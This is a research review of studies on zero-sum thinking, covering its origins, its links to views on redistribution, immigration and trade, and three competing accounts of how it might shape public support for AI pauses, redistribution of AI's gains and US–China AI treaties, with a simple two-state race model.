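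Barter provokes less zero-sum thinking than a car dealership does, which also counts against a popular evolutionary explanation that zero-sum thinking is left over from ancestors who competed over limited food. Barter is closer to how those ancestors lived, so on that explanation it should provoke more. Davidai and Tepper still think that scarcity in the distant past could explain why people have the tendency at all, but it does not predict when they will show it.

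### Do hard times make people zero-sum?

If scarcity encourages zero-sum beliefs, recessions should too, as Sirola and Pitesa (2017) argued in *Economic downturns undermine workplace helping by promoting a zero-sum construal of success*. In their account, little new wealth appears in a downturn, so one person's success is more likely to mean another's loss. Workers then apply this view even where it is false, and help colleagues less even when helping would not set them back.

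The first of Sirola and Pitesa's four studies combined World Values Survey answers from 59,694 people in 51 countries, given between 1995 and 2012, with each country's unemployment rate in the year of the survey. Each extra percentage point of unemployment went with an answer 0.05 points more zero-sum on the ten-point scale. At that rate, a ten-point rise in unemployment, as in a severe slump, would move the average answer by half a point. Adding unemployment to a model that already contained income, class, education, religion and other traits raised the share of variation it explained from 0.8% to 1.4%. They point out that this nearly doubles the figure, but it remains tiny.

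The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of respondents suggests, because everyone interviewed in the same country in the same year faces the same unemployment rate. The study therefore compares a limited number of economies and years. The main model groups respondents by country but not by country and year, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

Their experiments test cause more directly. In one, 231 American employees read a newspaper-style article describing the US economy as either in a downturn or in an upturn. Those who read about a downturn scored 3.48 on a five-point zero-sum scale, against 3.18 for those who read about an upturn. They then imagined a colleague who had misunderstood an assignment. Every good proposal would earn a bonus, so correcting the colleague would not hurt their own chances, yet only 67% of the downturn group said they would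 do it, compared with 83% of the upturn group. The articles had no significant effect on mood, so low mood is an unlikely explanation. A second experiment, with 212 employees and an established measure of helpfulness, gave similar results.

Some of the change in beliefs may have been reasonable. One item on the scale was that more good jobs for some employees mean fewer for others, and a person who has just read that the economy is shrinking has reason to agree. The drop in helping is harder to defend, though participants in this experiment only had to imagine helping.

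In a reanalysis of this work, *Economic Conditions Constitute Zero-Sum Beliefs as a Predictive and Classifiable Cognitive Structure*, Jingxuan, Changhao and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate the findings with Bayesian regression, which estimates how probable different sizes of effect are, and XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. They report "little evidence supporting the replicability of the original findings", but also conclude that socioeconomic factors shape zero-sum belief and make it predictable. Both findings can be true if a person's class or income helps to predict their answer while the state of the national economy adds little. However, predicting a belief from someone's circumstances does not show that the circumstances caused it.

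The reanalysis most weakens the claim that a recession makes a whole population more zero-sum. It provides less evidence about whether reading bad economic news shifts people's answers for a few minutes, because it used new statistical models and did not rerun the experiments. That effect rests on two samples of just over 200 people each. Chinoy and colleagues' result about economic growth in childhood does not depend on Sirola and Pitesa either, and it concerns a longer-term influence, the conditions of a person's first 20 years. Their finding that downward mobility has no clear effect is a further reason to doubt that hardship by itself makes people zero-sum.

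There is now little evidence that the public would start to think in more zero-sum terms within a year or two if AI systems put many people out of work. Lasting wage stagnation could have a more durable effect on people who grow up during it, but the World Values Survey estimate suggests that this effect would be small.

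## What zero-sum beliefs predict about redistribution, immigration and trade

Zero-sum scores seem to change slowly but vary widely between people. In the American survey behind the zero-sum index, Chinoy and colleagues found that higher-scoring respondents wanted more redistribution from rich to poor, more action against race and sex discrimination, and less immigration. Neither major American party offers that combination, since Democratic politicians mostly campaign for redistribution and Republican politicians for tighter borders.

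### From a belief to a policy

A person who believes that one group gains at another's expense still needs a reason to want the government to act. Chinoy and colleagues describe three: correcting a harm, fairness in how people got their money, and self-interest.

An externality is a cost that one party imposes on another without paying for it, such as the damage a factory does by polluting a river. The usual remedy is to tax or limit the activity. A person who thinks the rich became rich by making others poorer can similarly see an income tax as a charge for damage done. Chinoy and colleagues expect people to mind the damage more when an advantaged group inflicts it on a disadvantaged one.

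Fairness of process concerns how people got their money, regardless of the amount. Someone who cares about this might not tax a fortune that an inventor made from a popular product, but heavily tax an equal fortune that an employer made by underpaying staff. The tax would seem fair to them even if it did not lead any employer to pay better.

A person's self-interest depends on whether they belong to the group that gains or the group that loses, and it can conflict with their concern for harm and fairness. For example, a surgeon who earns $400,000 and believes that the rich gain at the expense of the poor has a moral reason to support higher taxes on people like herself and a financial reason to oppose them.

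The same belief can lead people to support a generous policy on redistribution and a restrictive one on immigration, because the two policies burden different people. Suppose a meatpacker who is a citizen agrees with all four statements in the index. If he thinks the plant's owners profit at his expense, taxing them repairs a harm, seems fair and raises his income. If he thinks immigrants at the plant earn their wages at his expense, keeping newcomers out also repairs a harm and protects his pay, but it may seem less fair to him because many immigrants are poorer than he is. Chinoy and colleagues give this as a reason why zero-sum thinking might increase opposition to immigration less than it increases support for redistribution.

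The contrast is sharper for attitudes to women's rights. *Zero sum mindset and its discontents*, a 2021 working paper, cites research in which men who saw gender status as zero-sum more often opposed gender-fair workplace policies. But in Chinoy and colleagues' survey, men who scored higher on the general zero-sum index were more likely to see discrimination against women and to favour preferential hiring for them. As with race, the difference probably depends on whether the question names the losing group. A man who believes that groups in general get ahead at others' expense may conclude that men got ahead at women's expense.

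### How strong the links are

Chinoy and colleagues turned the answers on each subject into a scale from 0 to 1 and estimated

policy view = state baseline + β × zero-sum index + controls.

β is the expected difference in the policy view between a person who scores 0 on the index and a similar person who scores 1. The redistribution scale combines six questions on topics such as universal health care, income support for the poor and whether the rich pay too little tax. The immigration scale has only two questions, one on increasing immigration and one on how much being born in the United States matters for being American.

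Chinoy and colleagues first controlled for characteristics such as age, gender and birth in the United States. They then added race, income, education and party, and finally other beliefs that earlier studies had linked to policy views. These included whether luck matters more than effort, how easily poor children can rise, how much people owe to strangers, and how much people trust others and the government. The index remained linked to all four policy scales at every step. It had almost no correlation with trust in other people (−0.01), which suggests that zero-sum thinking is not just a form of distrust. Zero-sum thinkers trusted the government slightly more than others did (0.19).

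β for redistribution is 0.1295 for households earning under $25,000 a year and 0.0673 higher, or 0.1968, for those earning $100,000 or more. If two of these high earners are alike on the controls but score 0.25 and 0.75 on the index, the more zero-sum one should score 0.1968 × 0.5 = 0.098 higher on the redistribution scale. Answers on that scale have a standard deviation of 0.215, so the gap is 0.46 standard deviations. The same calculation for two households earning under $25,000 gives a gap of 0.065, or 0.30 standard deviations.

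A gap of 0.5 on the index is large, at more than two standard deviations. Among high earners, a gap of one standard deviation goes with only about 0.19 standard deviations more support for redistribution. Party is a stronger predictor. In a simpler model, a one-standard-deviation move towards the Democrats goes with 0.50 standard deviations more support.

The table repeats the calculation for other groups and for immigration. It compares scores of 0.25 and 0.75, first on the full index and then on a version that leaves out the statement closest to the policy. For redistribution, that is the statement about income, and for immigration, it is the one about citizenship.

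| Policy view and group | Full index | Without the closest statement |
|---|---|---|
| More redistribution, households under $25,000 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| More redistribution, households of $100,000 or more | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| More redistribution, Republicans | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Less immigration, people with no immigrant parent or grandparent | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Less immigration, Democrats | 0.46 | 0.25 |

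*Differences in standard deviations of the policy view, calculated from Chinoy and colleagues' estimates.*

The drop that Chinoy and colleagues report is roughly half overall, but it is about two-thirds for the poorest households, some 40% for the richest and only 16% for Republicans. The remainder is what a person's views on subjects such as foreign trade and ethnic groups can predict about their views on taxes, and overlap cannot easily explain it.

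The stronger link between zero-sum thinking and support for redistribution among high earners is evidence against a purely selfish account. If people with zero-sum beliefs supported redistribution only because they expected to receive the money, the link should vanish or reverse among those who would pay. In the same survey, zero-sum thinking is also linked to support for gender equality more strongly among men than among women, and to awareness of racism more strongly among white respondents than among Black ones. Chinoy and colleagues conclude that zero-sum thinking is most influential when it conflicts with self-interest. Another possible explanation is that people who would benefit from a policy support it whatever they think about winners and losers, so zero-sum beliefs make less difference to their support.

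The pattern extends beyond the United States. In the World Values Survey, people who thought wealth comes at others' expense placed themselves further to the left and were more likely to want equal incomes and a ban on immigration. The link with immigration was weaker, as one would expect, since the survey question was about getting rich.

### Inside the parties, and national defence

Zero-sum thinking best predicts people's views where they depart from their party's position. The Republicans in the table differ by nearly a full standard deviation in their support for redistribution, and the link with zero-sum thinking stays strong when the income statement is dropped. Democrats with higher scores are more opposed to immigration. The index does little to predict which Republicans most oppose immigration or which Democrats most favour redistribution, because people who already agree with their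 party can't move much further in the same direction.

The same pattern appears in voting. About 8% of the Democrats in the survey had voted for Donald Trump in 2016. A Democrat scoring 0.75 on the index was about 7 percentage points more likely to have voted for him than a similar Democrat scoring 0.25. Among Republicans, the score made no significant difference, possibly because most of them vote for their party's candidate anyway. Chinoy told the American Economic Association, in *How a win–lose mindset affects political and policy preferences* (2026), that it is "somewhat rare" to find a worldview that does not simply follow political lines.

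Zero-sum thinking could divide supporters of the same party on any subject where the parties have not settled their positions. A highly zero-sum Republican probably supports redistribution more than other Republicans do, and a highly zero-sum Democrat probably supports immigration less than other Democrats do, but how either will vote is hard to predict without knowing which issue will decide their vote.

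Chinoy and colleagues report that more zero-sum people also tend to want the government to spend more on defence and national security. Party seems an unlikely explanation, because Democrats score higher on the zero-sum index on average and have usually been less keen on military spending than Republicans. More likely, people who think in zero-sum terms see another country's strength as a danger to their own. Consistent with this, Tolkin found that among 944 people, mostly from Los Angeles, Cincinnati and New York, those with higher general zero-sum scores tended to agree that America's power and success must decline if other countries become more powerful and successful.

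Still, the defence question doesn't specify a rival, so some respondents may have been thinking of terrorism and others of jobs at a local shipyard. Chinoy and colleagues found that zero-sum thinking is also associated with support for legal abortion and for gun rights, which no theory of international rivalry would predict. They leave all three associations for future research. The defence result is therefore a reason to expect zero-sum thinkers to be wary of falling behind a rival, but it doesn't directly show whether they would reject an agreement that limited both sides.

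### Immigration and who appears to lose

A general zero-sum outlook predicts attitudes to immigration less well than a specific zero-sum belief about immigrants. In a supplementary study of about 100 people in *The politics of zero-sum thinking* (Davidai and Ongis, 2019), participants who saw immigration as more zero-sum were more likely to support tough measures such as a border wall and the indefinite detention of illegal immigrants until deportation (r = 0.59). Political ideology alone accounted for 45% of the variation in support, and adding the zero-sum belief raised this to 60%. The belief still predicted support after controlling for prejudice against Mexican immigrants and a tendency to describe immigrants as savage or lacking morals.

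That last check matters because prejudice is the most obvious alternative explanation. People who dislike immigrants will readily agree that immigrants take jobs. The result suggests that some people oppose immigration because they expect to lose from it, not because they despise immigrants. But a correlation among 100 people cannot show which attitude came first, and the zero-sum belief overlaps heavily with opinions about immigration policy.

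The idea has a longer history in research on group conflict. Tolkin cites studies, including work by the psychologists Esses, Jackson and Armstrong (1998), in which people who saw their own group as competing with another opposed policies that would help the other group, even when those policies would not hurt their own. People who oppose such policies are either protecting their group's relative position rather than its income, or they believe that any help for outsiders must eventually hurt their own group.

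Davidai and Ongis also tested whether the link between politics and zero-sum beliefs depends on who appears to gain. They randomly assigned 186 US-born participants to one of two almost identical sets of statements. One described the rich as gaining at the expense of the poor, and the other described immigrants as gaining at the expense of people born in the United States. Participants agreed more with the statements about the rich, averaging 4.25 against 3.42. The more conservative participants were, the less they agreed with the statements about the rich (a correlation of −0.46) and the more they agreed with the statements about immigrants (0.27).

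### Trade, China and relative gains

People most often connect zero-sum thinking with foreign rivals when discussing trade. Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. Deep Seek Moment* (2025) used zero-sum thinking to explain why Americans reacted differently to two shocks. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States invested in science and education. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong AI model in early 2025, the post argued, Americans were more inclined to fear foreigners and resent universities. It cited Chinoy and colleagues as showing that zero-sum thinking had grown markedly, and said that such thinking fuels support for trade protection.

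They surveyed Americans between 2020 and 2023 and found that younger people were more zero-sum than older ones, but this does not show that the country as a whole became more zero-sum. None of the policy views they analysed concerned tariffs. The argument about trade may be right, but the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

Zero-sum thinking comes partly from people's tendency to see others' gains as their own losses, but not their own gains as others' losses. Tolkin reports that Americans agree more readily that China getting richer makes America poorer than that America getting richer makes China poorer.

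Roberts and Davidai found this asymmetry both when different people judged each direction and when the same people judged both. In the second design, the asymmetry can't come from two groups happening to hold different views, so people seem able to hold both inconsistent beliefs at once.

There are two explanations, which may both be right. Tolkin points out that people care more about losses than about equal gains, so a question about their own side's loss gets a stronger response. Davidai and Tepper emphasise threat, and describe research in which people more readily believed that the powerful gain at the expense of the weak than the reverse, because only the first idea is frightening.

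The asymmetry changes what a zero-sum belief implies for policy. A consistent zero-sum thinker would see every American export as a loss for somebody abroad, and might feel some guilt. Someone with the asymmetric belief would feel threatened by Chinese exports but not by American ones. They could want both tariffs on Chinese goods and free access to the Chinese market, and see no contradiction. They would probably also look first at what the other side gets when judging a bargain.

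Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, tested whether people reject bargains on those grounds, using a nationally representative sample. In October 2013 they asked Americans about their general views on trade, including whether it helps or hurts jobs at home and abroad. They counted anyone who said that it helped one country while hurting the other as seeing trade as zero-sum. About two months later, 2,350 of the same people read about a trade policy. Each was randomly assigned to read that it would create jobs in the United States and destroy them in the partner country, do the opposite, or create jobs in both. The number of jobs also varied, up to 1,000.

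People strongly favoured their own country. Average support for a policy was 69% higher when the United States gained jobs than when it lost them. Only 22% supported a policy that would eliminate one American job and create 1,000 abroad. One participant said that helping others should wait until Americans had taken care of their own.

Most people did not, however, want the other country to lose. As long as the United States gained, average support on a four-point scale was almost the same whether the partner country lost jobs (2.78) or gained them (2.74). Mutz and Kim call this benign neglect. The exceptions were people who had earlier described trade as zero-sum and people who generally preferred some groups to rank above others. These groups were more likely to support a policy that helped the United States and hurt its partner than one that helped both.

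Those groups wanted relative gains, not just more jobs at home. Mutz and Kim compare the attitude to an Eastern European folk tale in which God offers a peasant named Vladimir anything he likes, but says his neighbour Ivan will get twice as much. Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes, so that Ivan will lose both.

Zero-sum belief may therefore matter less for the average voter's opinion of an agreement than for a minority's. Most participants in this experiment judged a deal by its effect on Americans, and they tended to support one that clearly helped Americans even if foreigners also benefited. An opponent of such a deal would gain more by persuading the public that Americans would lose than by pointing out that the other country would win. But the partner was an unnamed country, and the stakes were jobs. People may care more about relative gains when the partner is China and the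 stakes are military.

### Do policy views produce the beliefs?

People might also reason backwards. Someone who already wants higher taxes may decide that the rich got their money at others' expense, because that makes higher taxes easier to defend. The index would then measure justifications that people adopted after forming their policy views.

Davidai and Ongis provide the best evidence for this objection. In six studies with 3,223 participants, they found that liberals and conservatives both think in zero-sum terms when it suits their politics. Liberals think the existing order takes from the weak, and conservatives think changes to it take from everybody else. In one study of 296 people, some read that easier college admission for Black students makes admission harder for white students, and others read the reverse. More conservative participants tended to agree with the first statement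 (0.35) and disagree with the second (−0.33). Both statements describe the same competition for places, so the facts of college admission cannot explain the reversal.

The same study also shows the limits of the objection. Ideology explained less than half of the variation in answers. Across the research, 73% of liberals and 57% of conservatives held the combination of beliefs that their politics would suggest, so many people's zero-sum beliefs did not serve their political side. The statements also named the groups involved, so participants could answer out of loyalty to a group. Three of the four statements in Chinoy and colleagues' index do not offer that opportunity.

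Several results count against the view that the index only records excuses for opinions people already hold. The index predicts Republicans' views on redistribution almost as well without the income statement. A Republican who favours redistribution might adopt the belief that the rich gain at others' expense to justify that position, but would have no obvious need to believe that trade works the same way. The scores also correlate with family history, such as a grandfather's occupation, which a person's current opinion on taxes cannot have changed.

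None of this proves that the general outlook causes the policy views. Something else in a family's history, such as religion, union membership or an experience of discrimination, could have produced both. The controls cover some of these possibilities, but no survey can measure all of them.

For trade, Mutz and Kim's experiment provides more direct evidence against the objection. The political scientists Fordham and Kleinberg had suggested that people first form an opinion on trade, perhaps from a union or a party, and then adjust their beliefs about its effects to match. Mutz and Kim decided at random who read that Americans would gain, so people's earlier opinions cannot explain why support rose, and beliefs about who gains do change opinions of a policy. But they did not randomly assign whether participants saw trade as zero-sum, so the finding that people who see it that way prefer their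 partner to lose is still a correlation.

An experiment that raised people's zero-sum scores and then asked them about taxes, immigration or defence would show more clearly whether the general outlook affects policy views. Tolkin's writing exercise about sport raised the scores slightly, but Tolkin studied policy views in a separate, non-experimental survey. For now, the index better predicts who holds a given opinion than how many people would change their minds if their zero-sum beliefs weakened.

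## Three views of how zero-sum thinking affects support for AI policy

People with high zero-sum scores tend to want both higher taxes on the rich and more defence spending. AI policy involves both redistribution and defence, so the same evidence can lead to opposite expectations about AI. On the rivalry view, zero-sum thinking turns the public against AI restraint and against agreements with rival states. On the restraint view, it raises support for slowing AI and redistributing its gains. On the other-causes view, it has little effect of its own, because people's opinions depend on how dangerous they think AI is, whom they trust and which party they support.

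Few of the scholars whose work supports these views were writing about public opinion on AI, so each case joins arguments from several fields.

### The rivalry view

1. The United States and China are competing for the lead in AI, and one country's lead is the other's deficit.
2. A country that falls behind may lose its security, so a prudent government watches the gap as well as its own progress.
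3. People with zero-sum beliefs care about that gap more than other people do.
4. A pause narrows the country's lead, and so does a treaty that the rival breaks or gains more from.
5. Therefore, the more zero-sum people are, the more they will oppose pauses and treaties.

The idea that governments must pay attention to the gap between their own country and others comes from realism, a school of thought in international relations that treats world politics as a struggle for security among states with no authority above them. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that because nobody can force states to keep their promises, a state has to worry that a partner will later use its gains against it. A state may therefore turn down a beneficial deal if its partner would gain more.

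Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, examines the formula Grieco used for this. In simpler notation, a state's satisfaction with a deal is

U = V − k(W − V),

where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state minds the gap. Suppose a deal gives the state 25 units and its partner 60. A state that refuses any deal in which the partner gains more will say no. But if k is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state accepts. Lieshout counts this as a flaw, because Grieco meant the coefficient to make cooperation harder. It also shows that concern about relative gains comes in degrees, and that a moderately worried state can accept an unequal deal.

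Lieshout also objects that Grieco neglects what happens if a state refuses to cooperate. A state may resent how much an ally gains from an alliance and still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. Someone who thinks an AI race could end in disaster for both countries has the same reason to accept a treaty that favours China somewhat.

### A race between two states

A small model shows how much concern about relative gains it takes to prevent mutual restraint. In it, two states each choose to hold back on AI or race, with the following payoffs.

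| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 each | 0 for the state, 1 for the rival |
| **State races** | 1 for the state, 0 for the rival | 0.5 each |

The numbers are illustrative. They represent a case where racing is dangerous enough that even a side that races alone does worse than it would if both held back.

Each state values an outcome at its own payoff minus *w* times its rival's payoff. A state cares only about its own payoff if *w* = 0 and sees the contest as purely zero-sum if *w* = 1. Grieco's formula ranks outcomes in the same order if *w* = k/(1 + k).

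If both states hold back, each values the result at 3 − 3*w*. If one state races while the other holds back, it gets 1 and its rival gets 0, so it values the result at 1. Mutual restraint is therefore stable only while 3 − 3*w* ≥ 1, which means *w* is at most 2/3. In Grieco's terms, that threshold is k = 2, so restraint breaks down only when a state gives the gap in payoffs more than twice as much weight as its own payoff.

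If both states race, each values the result at 0.5 − 0.5*w*. A state that stops alone gets 0 while its rival gets 1, which it values at −*w*. That is worse for any *w* of zero or more, so mutual racing is always stable. Two governments that care nothing about relative gains can end up racing because neither wants to be the only one to stop, so a race doesn't prove that anyone involved thinks in zero-sum terms.

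When both outcomes are stable, each state's better choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. Holding back is the better choice when that probability, *q*, is at least (1 + *w*) / (5(1 − *w*)). The table gives this threshold for several values of *w*.

| *w* | Value of both holding back | Value of racing alone | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
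| 0 | 3 | 1 | 20% |
| 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 40% |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 1 | 60% |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | No level is enough |

A state that cares more about relative gains needs more trust before it will hold back. In the last row, a purely zero-sum state values mutual restraint and mutual racing equally, at 0, so it doesn't object to equal limits in themselves. But it would cheat if it could, and would expect a similar rival to do the same. Even two purely zero-sum states would keep to a treaty if the penalty for cheating were worth more than 1. Supporters of the rivalry view should therefore expect zero-sum voters to object much more to an unenforced treaty than to an enforced one.

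Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, reached a similar conclusion about states in general. He argued that relative gains get in the way of cooperation between two states, but matter much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The AI model behaves as Snidal described, since it is not a prisoner's dilemma at *w* = 0 and becomes one only when *w* is between 2/3 and 1.

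Snidal also argued that relative gains matter less as the number of competitors grows. The usual explanation is that a state that loses ground to one partner may gain ground on everyone else. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal replied with a further proof. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, later attributed Snidal's result to two inaccurate assumptions. The dispute matters less for AI than for trade because two countries lead in AI, and Snidal and Grieco agree that relative gains are an obstacle when there are only two competitors.

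Robert Powell, the third participant in that exchange, tried to explain why states care about relative gains. According to *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), he argued that how much a state cares about the gap depends on its security, including whether attackers have the advantage over defenders. In the model, *w* can therefore be low for cars and high for missiles. For AI, it would depend on what people think a lead is worth. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some writers argue the first state to build superintelligence could take over the world. A voter who believes this has good reason to put *w* close to 1, even if they see most of life as positive-sum.

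### How officials and companies describe the race

American companies and officials have told the public for years that AI is a contest with China. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper ad telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this language back to 2017, when Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun a huge secret project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. One official later concluded that his claim was a sales pitch.

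Government bodies have used similar language. Rendall and colleagues cite a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by describing a race for global dominance. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was still calling for measures that would "slow geopolitical rivals".

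These speakers disagree about what winning means. People who expect AGI soon tend to picture a race whose winner gains lasting dominance, so a six-week delay could in principle lose everything. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of Chinese. That is a contest for market share, which can be divided, so a six-week delay would probably lose only a little of it.

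Companies have also used the race as an argument against regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told California voters that a state bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the idea behind this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that moving faster, even by a month, does more for a country's security than oversight could do by reducing risk. This belief assumes that a lead will last, that regulation slows companies down considerably, and that racing without safeguards makes the country safer on balance. Abiri rejects all three assumptions and thinks the belief survives partly because the public is "primed to see competition everywhere". The evidence cited for that remark is research on hawkish bias in foreign policy, not surveys about AI. The campaigns show that companies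 expect the argument to persuade voters, but they don't show whether it works.

Chinese official documents use different language. Transformer reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its main national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry to help the economy. The country's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that many countries can use at once. But a 2017 government plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI. Published plans would not reveal a secret project, and the writer of the Transformer article co-wrote a paper criticising the race narrative. Rendall and colleagues also argue that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, though they cite the same research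 team on the race narrative.

If that is right, some Americans may hold a zero-sum belief about China mainly because American speakers have described the relationship that way. Support for a treaty could then rise if leaders described it differently. The rivalry view can hold even if the belief is inaccurate, since voters act on what they believe.

### The restraint view

Supporters of the restraint view start from conflicts inside the country.

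1. People with a general zero-sum outlook apply it to AI. They think that the owners of AI gain at workers' expense, or that machines gain control at people's expense.
2. Someone who thinks that one party profits by harming another wants to stop the harm or make that party pay for it.
3. Slowing AI limits the harm, and taxing AI companies to pay the public compensates for it.
4. Jobs, wages and control over daily life are closer to most people than a contest between governments.
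5. Therefore, the more zero-sum people are, the more they will support slowing AI and redistributing its gains.

Chinoy and colleagues use the step from harm to policy to explain why zero-sum thinkers favour taxing the rich, so it has some support outside AI. The step works better for redistribution than for a pause. A tax takes money from the owners whom a zero-sum thinker blames and can give it to the people who lost, whereas a pause compensates nobody and comes too late for a translator who has already lost her clients to software. A person who resents the owners of AI but thinks the technology is here to stay could want heavy taxes on AI companies and no pause.

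People who fear losing control to machines prefer restraint to redistribution, because taxing machines cannot compensate them for that loss and only restraint would help. The restraint view therefore combines two groups of supporters, one drawn mainly to redistribution and the other mainly to slowing AI down.

These concerns can also lead people to support a treaty with China. If only the United States slows down, a company can buy a Chinese system to do the work that an American system would have done, and the worker is no better off. Someone who wants AI slowed to protect jobs therefore has a reason to want it slowed everywhere. Many people may never take this extra step, so these concerns should be more weakly linked to support for a treaty than to support for a domestic pause.

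Research on AI supports the claim that people's ideas about winners and losers come before their politics. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) argue that whether politicians can exploit AI for partisan gain will depend on whom the public thinks it helps and hurts. They surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians and used a statistical method to group people with similar answers into four types of belief. But a person can expect AI to produce both winners and losers without thinking that the winners' gains cause the losses. For example, the maker of a new medicine may prosper in the same year that a shopping centre fails. The restraint view depends on people believing in that causal connection.

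### The other-causes view

The other-causes view starts from the fact that people can fear an accident without believing that one side gains from another's loss.

1. A person who thinks AI could harm everyone has a reason to slow it, whoever would profit.
2. Support for a policy depends on trust in the people who would carry it out, including governments, companies and foreign signatories.
3. On an unfamiliar subject, many people adopt the position of the party they already support.
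4. Zero-sum scores may be related to perceived danger, trust and party, so zero-sum people may differ from others on AI for those reasons alone.
5. Therefore, among people who perceive the same danger, trust the same institutions and support the same party, the zero-sum score should predict nothing.

Existing research on AI opinion best supports explanations based on perceived danger and trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) links both to Americans' support for slowing or banning advanced AI. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a European study of how attitudes depend on one another, support for legal rules depends on trust, perceived risk and whether people think current EU regulation goes far enough.

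Party is a less convincing cause. In the European study ideology had no strong direct effect, and in the American one political orientation helped predict support for a ban but not for slowing down. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, starting from the observation that AI had not yet become strongly polarising. Voters cannot follow a party that has not taken a clear position, but party could become more important if the American parties settle on opposing positions, which the arguments of autumn 2026 may encourage.

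The claim that zero-sum scores are related to all three causes also needs checking. Controlling for a factor can remove the link between zero-sum scores and policy support only if that factor is related to the scores. In the data behind the zero-sum index, the score is at most weakly related to trust, and party explains little of the variation in it. Perceived danger is therefore the most likely rival explanation, but nobody has reported how strongly it correlates with the index.

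Even if the link disappeared after controlling for perceived danger, zero-sum thinking could still affect support by making AI seem more dangerous. Suppose that scoring one standard deviation higher on the index makes people see AI as 0.2 standard deviations more dangerous. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* reports that each standard deviation of perceived risk goes with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI. Zero-sum thinking would then raise support by 0.2 × 0.49, or about 0.1 standard deviations, entirely through perceived danger. A model that controlled for perceived danger would estimate this effect as zero.

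### What each view predicts

The table gives the direction of the link between a person's zero-sum belief and their support for each policy.

| View | Pause in AI development | Redistribution of AI's gains | Treaty with a rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Negative | None, or negative if people think the taxes would slow the country's own companies | Negative, but weaker if the limits are equal and enforced |
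| Restraint | Positive | Positive | Weakly positive |
| Other causes | None after controls | None after controls | None after controls |

Support for a pause is the best test of the three views because each predicts a different result. Support for redistribution does not help distinguish the rivalry view from the other-causes view if both predict no link with zero-sum thinking. For a treaty, the most informative comparison is between people who read that inspectors can catch cheating and people who do not, because only the rivalry view implies that this information will affect zero-sum thinkers much more than others.

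The views could all be partly right. Stantcheva (2024), in *Perceptions, Mindsets and Beliefs Shaping Policy Views*, proposes a framework in which self-interest, concern for society, and habits of thought, including zero-sum thinking and partisanship, all influence what people want from policy. Stantcheva applied it to taxes, climate action, inflation and trade, but not to AI.

### How one person can fit two views

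A truck driver who fears that AI will take his job and thinks that China gains from any American delay fits both the restraint view and the rivalry view. He may support a pause if a pollster asks him just after he has read about layoffs, but he may not if he has just watched a report on Chinese drones. His outlook is the same in both cases, but each answer follows from a different zero-sum belief, the first about workers and AI and the second about the United States and China.

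A survey that doesn't record which pairing respondents have in mind could miss both effects. For example, each extra standard deviation on the zero-sum index might raise support for a pause by 0.2 standard deviations among people thinking about owners and lower it by 0.2 among people thinking about China. If the two groups were the same size, the survey would show no average link, as the other-causes view predicts, even though zero-sum thinking had affected every answer.

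Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered an experiment that could show whether the frame people have in mind affects their responses to AI. Participants first say what they expect from AI. Wang then randomly assigns them to reflect on their economic group, their cultural group or neither, and measures their opinions about AI and how they divide donations between organisations. These groups are not the same as the three pairings, but asking workers to think of themselves as workers is close to pairing workers with owners.

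### The missing direct test

As of early December 2026, no known study has measured general zero-sum belief and support for an AI pause or treaty in the same people. Two registered studies come close, but neither registration lists a zero-sum measure or reports results. Betai and Chen (2025), in *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, planned to give some 3,500 to 4,000 people, mostly in low- and middle-income countries, different information about AI, including a module on geopolitical competition. Their outcomes include redistribution, regulation and support for global cooperation on AI. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show 1,500 people one of three videos, about technology that replaces workers, technology that makes workers more productive, or an unrelated economic idea, and then ask about redistribution, AI regulation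 and taxes on capital. *Devoured AI benevolence* covers both AI and a zero-sum mindset, but it concerns how employees behave at work, not what they want from government.

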